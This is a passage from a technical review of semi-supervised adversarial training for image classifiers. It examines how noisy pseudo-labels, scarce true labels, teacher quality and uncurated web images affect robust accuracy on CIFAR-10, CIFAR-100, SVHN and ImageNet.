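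The SVHN result also doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. Carmon and colleagues ran the same swap with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. This method comes with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer, however strong the attack that finds it. At a limit of 2/255, the share of test images with a correct and guaranteed answer was 65.0% without the extra images, 69.7% with pseudo-labels and 70.0% with true labels.

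### The same swap with a worse teacher

Uesato and colleagues made a similar comparison with far fewer labels and so more noise. They trained UAT++, which combines the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions, and compared it with a student that had the true label of every image. The robust accuracies are again for the 20-step attack, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.6/255) on SVHN.

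| Data set and label budget | Labelled images only | With pseudo-labels | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

By these figures, the pseudo-labelled images delivered 94% of the gain from fully labelled ones on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. Uesato and colleagues give higher shares, 97.6% and 97.9%, but those look like ratios of final accuracies, not of gains. The lower shares are still high, and they are better evidence of tolerance to label noise than the SVHN swap of Carmon and colleagues, because a teacher with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels makes many more mistakes. The result must be partly due to the part of the UAT++ loss that doesn't use the teacher's labels.

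### A grid of label accuracies

Zhang, Han and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion on the same data set and with the same label budget. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated the other 46,000 training images as unlabelled. They varied both the number of pseudo-labelled images and the accuracy of their labels, and trained a separate student for each combination, such as 20,000 images with 87% of the labels correct. The students were ResNet10s, which are small for this field. The group trained students for every combination once with Mądry-style adversarial training and once with TRADES, and tested each student on clean images and under PGD with five and ten steps.

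For a fixed number of images, better labels improved both standard and robust accuracy. Zhang, Han and colleagues call the improvement significant but do not state a rate. Adding images magnified the effect of label quality, helping when the labels were accurate and doing harm when they were inaccurate.

Some of that harm comes from diluting the labelled images with pseudo-labelled ones. Suppose 73% of the pseudo-labels are right. If the student trains on 4,000 labelled and 4,000 pseudo-labelled images, 13.5% of all its labels are wrong. With 46,000 pseudo-labelled images, the share is about 25%. Pseudo-label accuracy stays constant along the grid, but the share of wrong labels in the student's training set nearly doubles.

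A bigger problem is that Zhang, Han and colleagues don't explain how they produced the wrong labels. They may have flipped correct labels at random until 87% of the labels were correct, or taken the labels from teachers of different quality. Random flips and teacher errors can harm a student in different ways, so the grid can't be matched with either series in Uesato and colleagues' experiment.

Their other comparison avoids this problem by using real labellers. The 4,000 labelled images and the pseudo-labelled ones went into adversarial training with labels of three qualities:

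- labels from a standard teacher, about 73% of them right on CIFAR-10 and 82% on SVHN
- labels from their own improved labelling method, 80% to 90% right on CIFAR-10 and 89% to 92% on SVHN
- the true labels

Better labels gave higher standard and robust accuracy on both data sets, with both robust losses and on two network designs. A teacher's real mistakes evidently reduce robustness in this range. The tests were weak, though. The five-step version of the attack changed each pixel value by 0.003 per step, so starting from the original image it could change a value by at most 0.015, about half the permitted 0.031. The 20-step version could at least reach the limit.

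Zhang, Han and colleagues call label quality the bottleneck, but they reached that diagnosis partly by elimination. They left image collection out of their study and thought that robust training methods had more or less reached their limits, which left the labels. They used two robust losses and two network designs to confirm that better labels help with each, but they didn't measure how much the loss or the network limits robustness. Their experiments show that bad labels limit the student's robustness, but not that labels limit it more than the network's size or the robust loss does.

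### How far do the results conflict?

| | UAT noise test | Accuracy grid | SVHN swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for the student | 4,000 | 4,000 | 73,000 |
| Pseudo-labelled images | 16,000 | Up to 46,000 | 531,000 |
| Wrong pseudo-labels | Up to about 50% | Varied, 13% in the example | 1.6% |
| Origin of the errors | Random flips or teachers | Not stated | One teacher |
| Student network | 28 layers, wide | 10 layers | 16 layers, wide |
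| Attack | 20-step gradient attack | PGD, 5 and 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts |

Much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. Uesato and colleagues emphasize how much better a student does with noisy labels than with no unlabelled images, while Zhang, Han and colleagues emphasize how much worse it does than with perfect labels. Both gaps can exist for the same student. At 50% random noise, the UAT-FT student scored 8.0 points above its result without the extra images and up to ten points below its result with clean labels on them.

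The SVHN swap doesn't contradict anybody, since its noise rate is below anything that the other two groups cared about.

Results still conflict for teachers with between 7% and 27% error. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy stayed roughly flat up to 23% label error, whereas Zhang, Han and colleagues saw a clear benefit from raising label accuracy from 73% to between 80% and 90%. One likely reason is that the second group used up to almost three times as many pseudo-labelled images for the same 4,000 true labels. The robust loss may be another. In their comparison of labellers, Zhang, Han and colleagues gave the TRADES stability penalty a weight of 1, while Carmon and colleagues gave it a weight of 6. A smaller weight makes the student more dependent on the labels. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because UAT-FT has no label-free term and still tolerated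 the noise.

The measured loss of robustness could also depend heavily on the length of training. When Chen and colleagues flipped 20% of all CIFAR-10 labels at random, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.4 points at the best epoch and 12.6 points at the last. Two groups could therefore train on identical labels and report opposite findings because one stopped earlier. Uesato and colleagues tuned the learning-rate schedule for their main CIFAR-10 experiments on a validation set with 10,000 true labels, although the student was allowed to train on only 4,000. Someone who is really short of labels couldn't tune the schedule this way.

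A weak attack overstates every student's robustness, but not always by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues compared a UAT++ model trained with 200,000 web images against the published TRADES model, using the same kind of network. UAT++ led by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.77 under the stronger MultiTargeted attack. The 6.3-point lead with a 48%-error teacher was measured with the same 20-step attack, so it might shrink a good deal under a stronger one. The effect on the slope is harder to guess, because it depends on whether the weak attack overstates robustness more for students trained on noisy labels than for those trained on clean ones.

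### Evidence since 2019

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either CIFAR-10 noise test with AutoAttack. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but any of its training labels could be flipped, and it used no teacher.

Wu and colleagues report much larger losses on CIFAR-100. As the share of wrong pseudo-labels grew from 30% to around 50%, standard accuracy fell by around 30% and robustness by around 20%. If these are percentage points, the student lost 1.5 points of standard accuracy for each point of noise, more than it would lose by copying all its teacher's mistakes. So either the percentages are relative to the starting accuracy, or something else changed along with the noise, most likely a drop in the number of true labels. The results suggest that the flat stretch on CIFAR-10 ends well before 30% noise on a harder task, but they don't isolate the effect of noise.

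Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, provide some indirect support for tolerance of label noise, although they set out to control the amount of data rather than the noise. They tested how few unlabelled images the method needs, favouring images close to the decision boundary while keeping some from further away. With a fifth to a tenth of the unlabelled data, their best methods reached nearly the same robust accuracy as training on all of it. A teacher is least reliable near its decision boundary, so the selected images probably had more wrong labels than average and were still worth including.

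Two papers from neighbouring fields disagree about how much harm a wrong label does when it steers the attack during training. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies models that learn from labelled images of one kind, such as photographs, and must work on unlabelled images of another, such as sketches. Replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels when generating the adversarial examples hardly changed robustness. The paper's explanation is that an attack only has to produce an image of some wrong class, which it can do even from a noisy label. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, argues that wrong labels do more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training. If the teacher labels a real anomaly "normal", the attack pushes it deeper into the anomalous region, just as the mislabelled cat moves further into the cat region under UAT-FT. According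 to *FrameShield*, this mismatch can become so persistent that training never converges. *FrameShield* supports its claim with a mechanism rather than a measurement, while the measurement in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* covers only the label's role in generating the attack.

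## How do scarce labels and a better teacher change the damage?

In the 2019 experiments that controlled the noise rate, every student still trained on several thousand true labels. Having only a few hundred labels makes the teacher worse and also leaves the student with fewer true labels.

### Robust accuracy as the label budget shrinks

Wu and colleagues tested UAT++ with as few as 45 labelled images. They wrote their own version because the original code was never public. They held back a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation, kept true labels on a small share of the other 45,000, and treated the rest as unlabelled. Every network was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design.

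| Share with true labels | Number of true labels | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,500 | 76.3% | 46.1% | 60% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 70.4% | 42.7% | 61% |
| 1% | 450 | 49.8% | 27.2% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 225 | 41.5% | 22.3% | 54% |
| 0.2% | 90 | 31.8% | 17.9% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 24.9% | 11.3% | 45% |

Robust accuracy falls by only 3.4 points when the share of labels used drops from 10% to 5%, but by 15.5 points when it drops from 5% to 1%. With 45 labels, the student's accuracy under attack is barely above the 10% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

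Harder data sets need more labels. On CIFAR-100, UAT++'s accuracy under AutoAttack stayed below 20% even with 10% of the labels, or 45 per class. On TinyImageNet, it was 9.3% with a tenth of the labels and 9.9% with a fifth, compared with 17.4% for TRADES trained on all of them. Doubling the labels should have improved the TinyImageNet teacher substantially, yet the student's standard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Something other than the labels may have limited the student, perhaps the settings of the new implementation.

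The smallest label budgets are also less realistic than they look. Wu and colleagues chose the best saved version of each student by its robust accuracy on the validation images, which required 5,000 true labels, over a hundred times as many as the 45 in the last row. They also spread the labels evenly over the classes, whereas a random draw of 45 CIFAR-10 labels would miss at least one class about one time in twelve, and one of 450 CIFAR-100 labels would typically miss one class.

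Carmon and colleagues varied the number of labels in an appendix to their 2019 paper, using a much larger pool of images. They kept the labels of between 2,000 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and added the rest to their 500,000 unlabelled web images, so the total number of images stayed the same. With 8,000 labels, the student was about as robust as the published TRADES model, which had 50,000 labels and no web images. With 2,000 labels, it was only about two points worse, at roughly 53% accuracy under their PGD attack.

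The UAT++ student with 2,250 labels had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, so students trained with similar numbers of labels can differ by more than seven points. Carmon and colleagues had almost 13 times as many unlabelled images and used a much larger network. They also used all 50,000 labels to select their web images.

Carmon and colleagues saw this experiment as confirmation that pseudo-labels only have to be "good enough", although the student with 2,000 labels had robust accuracy about nine points below the 62.5% that their student reached with all 50,000 labels.

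### The case against pseudo-labels

In *Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-label, High-data Regime*, Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) noted that robust accuracy in the 2019 papers drops by about ten points when only a tenth of the labels remain, and they called the decline with fewer labels catastrophic. Two of them, Huang and Kohli, had helped to develop UAT.

They argue that the decline casts doubt on the one-label theorem of Uesato and colleagues. That theorem assumes two classes so far apart that a teacher trained on one example almost never errs. A teacher trained on 500 CIFAR-10 labels errs often, so the experiments show that photographs don't meet the theorem's conditions, but they don't refute the theorem.

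Gowal and colleagues proposed a method without pseudo-labels, Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents (BYORL). It is self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from a task that needs no labels. Here the task is to recognise that two altered versions of a photograph belong together:

1. Make two versions of an image, v and v′, by random cropping and colour changes.
2. Pass v′ through a "target" network, which outputs a list of numbers z′ that describes the image.
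3. Pass v through an "online" network, which tries to predict z′. Use PGD to find the permitted perturbation δ of v that makes this prediction worst.
4. Adjust the online network so that it predicts z′ better from the perturbed version.

If κ(v) is the online network's prediction, the training loss is

$$2 - 2\,\min_{\delta}\;\cos\big(\kappa(v+\delta),\, z'\big)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The target network's parameters are a slowly moving average of the online network's parameters. This discourages the two networks from settling on the same output for every image, which would satisfy the loss perfectly.

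Gowal and colleagues used labels only after this training. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs using only the labelled images, so no image received a pseudo-label.

On CIFAR-10 with few labels, BYORL was up to twice as accurate under attack as UAT-FT, whose teacher learned only from the labelled images. BYORL's results with 500 labels matched or beat those of UAT-FT with 5,000 to 10,000. When labels were plentiful, BYORL was a few percentage points worse at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Both methods used the same network design and faced a strong attack that combined most of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted.

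BYORL's best results came under a different limit, which caps the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) at 128/255. With 500 labels and the 500,000 web images of Carmon and colleagues, it reached 75.5% robust accuracy, compared with 72.9% for the best published method that used all the labels. Without the web images, the corresponding figures were 65.4% and 69.2%.

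At the usual 8/255 limit, BYORL reached only about 43% on CIFAR-10 without web images, and true labels for more than 5% of the images brought no further gain. The highest figure that Gowal and colleagues report at this limit is 52.8%. They had expected BYORL to have a clear advantage on CIFAR-100, where a teacher has ten times as many classes to confuse, but the results were as mixed as on CIFAR-10. They suspect that matching two heavily altered views of an image becomes too hard when a strong attack alters one of them further.

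Nearly all of BYORL's robustness came from the training stage without labels, and the labels served only to map the learned features to classes. When Gowal and colleagues trained the final linear classifier without attacks, robust accuracy fell only from 52.8% to 50.9%. But when they put an adversarially trained linear classifier on top of a network trained without attacks, robust accuracy was 0.05% at the 128/255 limit.

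### Which effect of scarcity does the damage?

Scarce labels harm a student trained on pseudo-labels because the teacher makes more mistakes and the student has fewer true labels to offset them.

BYORL has no teacher, so its results show how much damage a shortage of true labels can do without any pseudo-label noise. Gowal and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a limit of 4/255. They tested it with a somewhat weaker attack than the one they used on CIFAR-10.

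| Share of ImageNet labels | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 70% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 41.6% | 67% |
| 1% | 47.1% | 31.6% | 67% |

Robust accuracy fell by almost 14 points even though every label was correct, and nearly all of that fall came from lower standard accuracy. A drop in standard accuracy when labels are scarce therefore does not prove that the pseudo-labels were noisy.

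The direct effect of scarce labels should be much smaller for a pseudo-label student, because it also learns the classes from the teacher's guesses. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of the unlabelled images. If 10% of the student's images have true labels, 18% of all its labels are wrong. If only 1% do, 19.8% are wrong. Doubling the teacher's error rate would double either figure, which is a much larger change.

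The calculation changes if training gives the labelled images extra weight. Carmon and colleagues took half of every training batch from the labelled images. If they did the same in the experiment with 2,000 labels, the student saw each labelled image 274 times as often as each pseudo-labelled one. A few true labels can then influence the student strongly, but it may also memorise those images.

Separating the two effects by experiment means keeping the labels fixed and changing only the teacher.

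### Two networks that correct each other

Zhang, Han and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a method they call robust co-training. Their first attempt, which rewarded two networks for agreeing, had failed because the networks became nearly identical after about 350 passes through the data.

The remedy was to make each network resist the perturbations that fool the other. For every image, a one-step attack finds a small perturbation that misleads network 1. Network 2 then has to give the perturbed image the same answer that network 1 gives the clean one, and the same happens with the roles reversed. For network 1, a labelled image x with label y, and an unlabelled image u, the loss is

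$$\mathrm{CE}(f_1(x), y) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{JS}(f_1(u), f_2(u)) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{JS}(f_1(x), f_2(x')) + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{JS}(f_1(u), f_2(u'))$$

JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and x′ and u′ are the images perturbed to fool network 1. The second term rewards agreement between the networks. The last two keep the networks different by penalizing perturbations that fool both. Zhang, Han and colleagues gave the agreement term a weight of 10 and each of the last two a weight of 0.5.

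Two networks can correct each other only where they disagree, so it matters that their mistakes differ. Suppose each mislabels 27% of the unlabelled images. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every image, and the 27% stay wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 7% of the images, and exactly one would be wrong on 39%. On that 39%, the disagreement pushes the mistaken network to change its answer, whereas a single network that is confidently wrong gets no such push. But the disagreement pushes the correct network equally, so improvement isn't guaranteed, and two networks trained on the same 4,000 labels will share many mistakes.

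This co-training method raised label accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 73% to between 80% and 90% and made the students more robust. The co-trained pair improved as the pool of unlabelled images grew from 4,000 to 46,000, but an ordinary teacher didn't, because it never trained on those images.

### A teacher trained with FixMatch

A later semi-supervised method, FixMatch, achieves similar label accuracy with far fewer true labels and only one network. During training, it makes two copies of each unlabelled image. The weak copy is slightly shifted or flipped, while the strong copy has heavily altered colours, contrast or shape. If the network gives one class a probability above a threshold τ on the weak copy, that class becomes the target for the strong copy. Otherwise FixMatch skips the image for now. The loss for an unlabelled image is

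$$\mathbb{1}\big[\max p(\text{weak}) > \tau\big]\;\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat y,\; p(\text{strong})\big)$$

where ŷ is the top class on the weak copy and the first factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and combined 64 labelled images with 320 unlabelled ones at each step.

The strong alterations may help the network classify some of the images that a teacher trained only on labels gets wrong. If the network recognises a cat in daylight and has to give the same answer for a much darker copy, it also learns something about cats in dark rooms. As it grows more confident about images of those cats, they pass the confidence threshold and help it learn from still darker images. A confident mistake can spread the same way.

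Wu and colleagues used FixMatch as the first stage of their method, SNORD. To test what FixMatch contributes, they left out the rest of SNORD and trained one student with labels from a standard teacher and another with labels from a FixMatch teacher.

| Data set and label budget | Teacher | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | Standard | 55.6% | 31.7% | 57% |
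| CIFAR-10, 1% | FixMatch | 79.9% | 48.7% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | Standard | 33.9% | 14.5% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | FixMatch | 48.6% | 22.8% | 47% |

On each data set, the two students had the same number of true labels, so the teacher accounts for the whole difference between them. On CIFAR-10, that difference is 17.0 points of robust accuracy. Increasing the UAT++ student's labels from 450 to 4,500 raised its robust accuracy by 19.0 points. A better teacher therefore helped almost as much as ten times the labels, which suggests that most of the damage from scarce labels comes from the teacher's mistakes.

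Robust accuracy under full SNORD supports this. It was 49.7% with 90 CIFAR-10 labels and 49.1% with 4,500. A fiftyfold difference in the number of true labels made no difference to robustness once the teacher was good enough. (The parts of SNORD that deal with wrong labels in the second stage added less than a point in the comparison of teachers.)

These results also narrow the conclusion that Gowal and colleagues drew in 2021, because the pseudo-labelling that collapsed then used a teacher trained only on the labelled images. A ResNet-18 student with 450 labels and a FixMatch teacher had 48.7% robust accuracy without any web images, while BYORL reached about 43% with a larger network.

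FixMatch still needs some labels. With 5% of the CIFAR-100 labels, more than 40% of its pseudo-labels were wrong. With 1%, or four to five images per class, SNORD had only 19.0% robust accuracy, barely above the 18.4% of its best competitor. Wu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to SNORD's many wrong pseudo-labels.

### Four fifths of the loss is standard accuracy

In the comparison of teachers, the bad teacher damaged standard accuracy more than stability. Robust accuracy is the product of the two. On CIFAR-10, the FixMatch teacher multiplied robust accuracy by 1.54, with standard accuracy rising by a factor of 1.44 and stability by a factor of 1.07. On CIFAR-100, it multiplied robust accuracy by 1.57, with factors of 1.43 for standard accuracy and 1.10 for stability.

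Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so each factor's share of the difference doesn't depend on which change is counted first, as it would in percentage points. Standard accuracy accounts for 84% of the difference on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100. Misclassifying more clean images therefore explains roughly four fifths of the robustness that a student loses to a bad teacher.

Because the number of true labels stays the same, this is better evidence than the UAT++ results at different budgets that teacher errors mainly harm standard accuracy. It doesn't show that a teacher's errors differ from random label flips in this respect, because Wu and colleagues didn't train a student on random flips at the same noise rate.

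### When the teacher is good, robustness barely falls

SNORD's results at different budgets show an unexpected pattern. With UAT++, stability fell as labels became scarcer. With SNORD it rose.

| Data set | Labels | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 82.7% | 49.1% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 80.6% | 49.5% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 76.8% | 49.7% | 65% |
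| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 71.7% | 47.1% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 52.0% | 23.9% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 48.1% | 23.4% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 44.1% | 22.5% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 35.4% | 19.0% | 54% |

When the share of CIFAR-10 labels used fell from 10% to 0.2%, the student lost almost six points of standard accuracy but no robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, going from 10% to 1% lowered standard accuracy by 16.6 points and robust accuracy by 4.9. Robust accuracy would have dropped by about 7.6 points if the standard accuracy losses had fallen equally on images that are hard to attack and images that are easy to attack.

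We would expect this if a teacher's mistakes fell mostly on images that the student would misclassify under attack anyway. The UAT++ results are evidence against that idea, but they came from much worse teachers. Both may be right. When a good teacher has fewer labels, its first new mistakes may be on hard images, which were already fragile. A teacher trained on 450 images alone also gets easy images wrong, and robust accuracy then falls about as fast as the product formula predicts.

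The rise in stability might instead come from softer training targets, rather than from where the mistakes fall. SNORD's targets contain the teacher's class probabilities, and a teacher with fewer labels may be less certain, which would make the targets softer and could reduce robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues ran each setting only once, though two runs at 5% of the labels differed by about a tenth of a point under AutoAttack, far less than the changes in the table.

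On CIFAR-10, pseudo-label quality no longer limits the student's robustness once a FixMatch teacher has about 90 labels. Beyond that, more labels make the student more accurate on clean images but not under attack, so something else must limit its robustness, such as the network's size, the robust loss or the number of images. On CIFAR-100 with only a few labels per class, the teacher still limits robustness.

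### The 30% and 20% falls on CIFAR-100

When the noise rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 30% to around 50%, Wu and colleagues saw standard accuracy fall by around 30% and robustness by around 20%. These drops would show extreme sensitivity to noise if they were in percentage points.

Their other results rule out that reading. With 2% of the labels, SNORD had 22.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which they say reaches 90% of the robust accuracy of full supervision. Full supervision therefore gives at most about 25%. A fall of 20 points would leave 5% or less, yet the student with the standard teacher still had 14.5%, even though more than half of that teacher's labels were presumably wrong.

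The percentages are almost certainly relative to full supervision, as Wu and colleagues state for a neighbouring plot. A 20% fall in robust accuracy is then about five points. The standard accuracy of full supervision is uncertain, but a fully supervised method they compare against has 56.1%, and a 30% fall from that is about 17 points. SNORD lost almost exactly these amounts, 4.9 points of robust accuracy and 16.6 points of standard accuracy, when the share of CIFAR-100 labels it used fell from 10% to 1%.

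On this reading, each extra point of noise lowers standard accuracy by about 0.8 points and robust accuracy by about 0.25. The first figure is close to the 0.78 that Uesato and colleagues measured in ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result is therefore consistent with the earlier ones, though some of the drop in accuracy may again come from having fewer true labels.

### Robust pretraining

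A network can also be pretrained on the unlabelled images before any labels are used. ACL and DynACL++, the two strongest earlier methods in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, do this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered versions of the same image and tell them apart from other images. Both methods also attack the images during pretraining, so the network is already fairly robust before it is trained on labels.

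Pretraining helps most when labels are very scarce. With 45 CIFAR-10 labels, DynACL++ had 44.3% robust accuracy, compared with 11.3% for UAT++ and 47.1% for SNORD. Both the teacher and the student start from the pretrained network, so the improvement over UAT++ doesn't come only from better pseudo-labels.

Wu and colleagues also started the SNORD student from DynACL++'s pretrained weights while keeping the FixMatch teacher. Robust accuracy rose from 49.5% to 50.4% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels, but fell from 23.4% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100 with 5%. They conclude that noisy labels can cancel out the advantage of a robust starting point, although a 0.2-point difference is too small to show much on its own.

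The two routes take about the same computing time. SNORD's two stages took about 32 hours on CIFAR with a single consumer graphics card. ACL and DynACL++ took around 30 hours for pretraining and another two to three for the rest.

### Teachers that need no labels

A large pretrained model can serve as the teacher without being trained on the task, which is called zero-shot labelling. CLIP, for example, learned from images and their captions, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names. The error rate of such a teacher doesn't depend on the label budget, so scarce labels would no longer cause pseudo-label noise and would only leave the student with fewer true labels.

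Chung and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels*, studied zero-shot labels in semi-supervised learning without adversarial attacks. For images, they used CIFAR-100 with 100, 200 or 400 true labels and generated the zero-shot labels with two sizes of CLIP. They warn that zero-shot labels can be unreliable and biased towards the kind of data the labelling model was trained on. A student trained on zero-shot labels as if they were true can do worse than one trained without zero-shot labels.

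Chung and Chen use a network with a shared body and two output layers. One layer learns the real task from the true labels and a FixMatch-style loss, while the other learns to predict the zero-shot labels. Correct zero-shot labels improve the shared body, and wrong ones do less harm because they never directly train the layer that gives the final answers. Across eight data sets of images, text and sound, Chung and Chen report up to 56% less error than standard semi-supervised methods. They left out CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 because recent semi-supervised methods already come close to the best possible accuracy on them with few labels.

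There seems to be no published test of adversarial training on zero-shot labels. The most promising task to try would be one like CIFAR-100 with a few labels per class, where FixMatch still makes many mistakes. Even there, zero-shot labels might not help. CLIP may confuse two classes because their names are ambiguous or because it was trained on few images that small, and it would then mislabel whole groups of photographs in the same way.

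### Would a robust teacher be better?

All the teachers so far were trained for accuracy on clean images. An adversarially trained teacher would make about three times as many mistakes on CIFAR-10, even with all the labels. With few labels the gap may well be wider, since robust training needs more data.

The argument for a robust teacher is based on soft labels. Dong and colleagues found that labels softened by a robust network nearly eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. A robust teacher might therefore provide useful class probabilities for perturbed images, even if a standard teacher classifies clean images more accurately.

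Existing methods provide only indirect evidence on this. The co-trained networks of Zhang, Han and colleagues learn to resist small one-step perturbations and still label better than an ordinary teacher, but they also learn from the unlabelled images, which probably explains most of the improvement. DynACL++'s teacher starts from robustly pretrained weights and then trains normally. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues found that its labels were less accurate than FixMatch's, and that students trained on them under otherwise identical conditions had lower standard and robust accuracy. None of these experiments compares robust and standard teachers with the same data and training budget, so it is still unclear whether a robust teacher's better soft labels would make up for its extra mistakes.

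## Do uncurated and generated images bring a different kind of noise?

A photograph of a fox has no correct label among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A teacher trained on those classes divides all its probability among them, so it must assign the fox one of their labels, perhaps "dog". A more accurate teacher would confuse cats and dogs less often, but it would still mislabel the fox unless it could reject images, which the teachers in robust self-training and UAT cannot do.

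These errors also affect test accuracy less directly than errors on images of the CIFAR-10 classes. If a teacher labels dark-room cats "dog", the student repeats the mistake on similar test images. But the CIFAR-10 test set has no fox class, so calling foxes dogs lowers the student's accuracy only if the foxes move its boundary between dogs and some other class, or take up capacity it needs for real examples of the CIFAR-10 classes. The teacher's error rate on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't measure this kind of noise.

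### Filtering 80 Million Tiny Images

Most pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection behind CIFAR-10, show none of the ten classes. The people who labelled CIFAR-10 also rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one instance of the object. Both 2019 groups used a classifier instead of human labellers to select images.

Uesato and colleagues kept images that had been found with search terms narrower than a CIFAR-10 class, such as a breed of dog. This left about 2 million images, of which a million belonged to "dog" and only 50,000 to "deer" or "frog". A classifier with 96.0% test accuracy then estimated the probability that each image showed its class. They discarded images below 50% and kept the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class by probability.

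Carmon and colleagues ignored the search words. Their selection classifier learned its "everything else" class from a million random web images, and it distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other web images with 93.8% accuracy. If the classifier wrongly accepted 6.2% of the 65.8 million candidates, about four million irrelevant images would get through, eight times as many as the group wanted in total. Taking only the most confident matches removes most of them.

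Ranking by confidence favours typical images, which a teacher can usually label already, and keeps the mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. Many of the images selected as "frog" or "deer" showed neither animal, and Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90% to 95% of their 500,000 images were relevant. So 25,000 to 50,000 images probably had no correct label, more than the 20,000 or so that a teacher with 96% accuracy would mislabel if every image belonged to a class. The group chose not to tune the filter further, partly because some irrelevant data made the test more realistic.

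### More images, lower accuracy

Uesato and colleagues trained the same 34-layer network with UAT++ on all of CIFAR-10 plus each of their three web sets. The first row is the published TRADES model, which used no web images.

| Web images added | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 52.6% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.6% | 61% |
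| 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.4% | 62% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 49.0% | 63% |

They attribute the fall at 500,000 to a larger share of images unlike those in CIFAR-10. Stability hardly changed, so the whole loss came from standard accuracy, which dropped by 7.5 points. A bad teacher also mainly lowers standard accuracy, so the pattern fits their explanation.

The gains at the smaller sizes are fragile. In the first version of the paper, the group removed only exact copies of test images from the web sets, and robust accuracies were 0.5 to 2 points higher. That difference is about as large as the best 34-layer model's lead over TRADES.

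The 500,000-image set also differs from the others in ways unrelated to out-of-class images. Some classes had fewer than 50,000 images above the 50% threshold, so the group filled the gaps with random duplicates. Even if "deer" had 50,000 candidates to itself, the smallest set would use only the best fifth of them, while the largest would use all of them. For "dog", the largest set uses only the top 5%. If poor images caused the drop in accuracy, it should have been largest on the rare classes.

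Network size is another possible cause. With the larger web sets, robust accuracy was low even on the training images, a sign that the network was too small to fit them. On the 200,000-image set, a 106-layer network raised robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack from 53.4% to 56.3%. The published results include no deeper network trained on 500,000 images.

An experiment with fewer labels shows more clearly how much unsuitable images reduce robustness. Uesato and colleagues repeated their UAT++ test with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, but drew the 32,000 unlabelled images from the 200,000-image web set instead of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under the 20-step attack fell by 5.5 points, to 48.6%, whereas replacing true labels with pseudo-labels had lowered it by only 1.4 points.

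The web images still gave about three quarters of the improvement over training on the labelled images alone. Foxes may not explain the missing quarter. A teacher trained on 4,000 labels probably mislabels real cats and dogs more often in web photographs than in CIFAR-10 images, and the confidence filter had removed the harder images, which may be the most useful for training. The group suspected that the mismatch between web and CIFAR-10 images mattered more than label noise.

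### Why did the other 500,000 images help?

Carmon and colleagues also varied the number of web images, but they drew their smaller sets at random from the full 500,000, so quality stayed constant as the number grew. The student gained about half as much from 100,000 images as from 500,000. With one set of 40,000, it did worse than TRADES, which they attributed to training settings that didn't suit so few images. Uesato and colleagues instead built each larger set by going further down the confidence ranking, so quality fell as quantity rose. The two results are consistent, since more images of the same quality help and adding worse ones can cancel the benefit.

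The weighting of the loss doesn't explain the difference, because both groups gave the labelled images and the web images equal total weight. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 web images changed which images shared that weight, but not the total.

To test relevance separately, Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their selected set with random web images, keeping the total at 500,000. They used a smaller network than in the main experiment and compared each student with a baseline trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which had 52.1% robust accuracy under their PGD attack.

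- With about 80% of the selected images left, the student did nearly as well as with all of them.
- With half left, it still gained noticeably.
- With none left, it gained almost nothing but also lost nothing.

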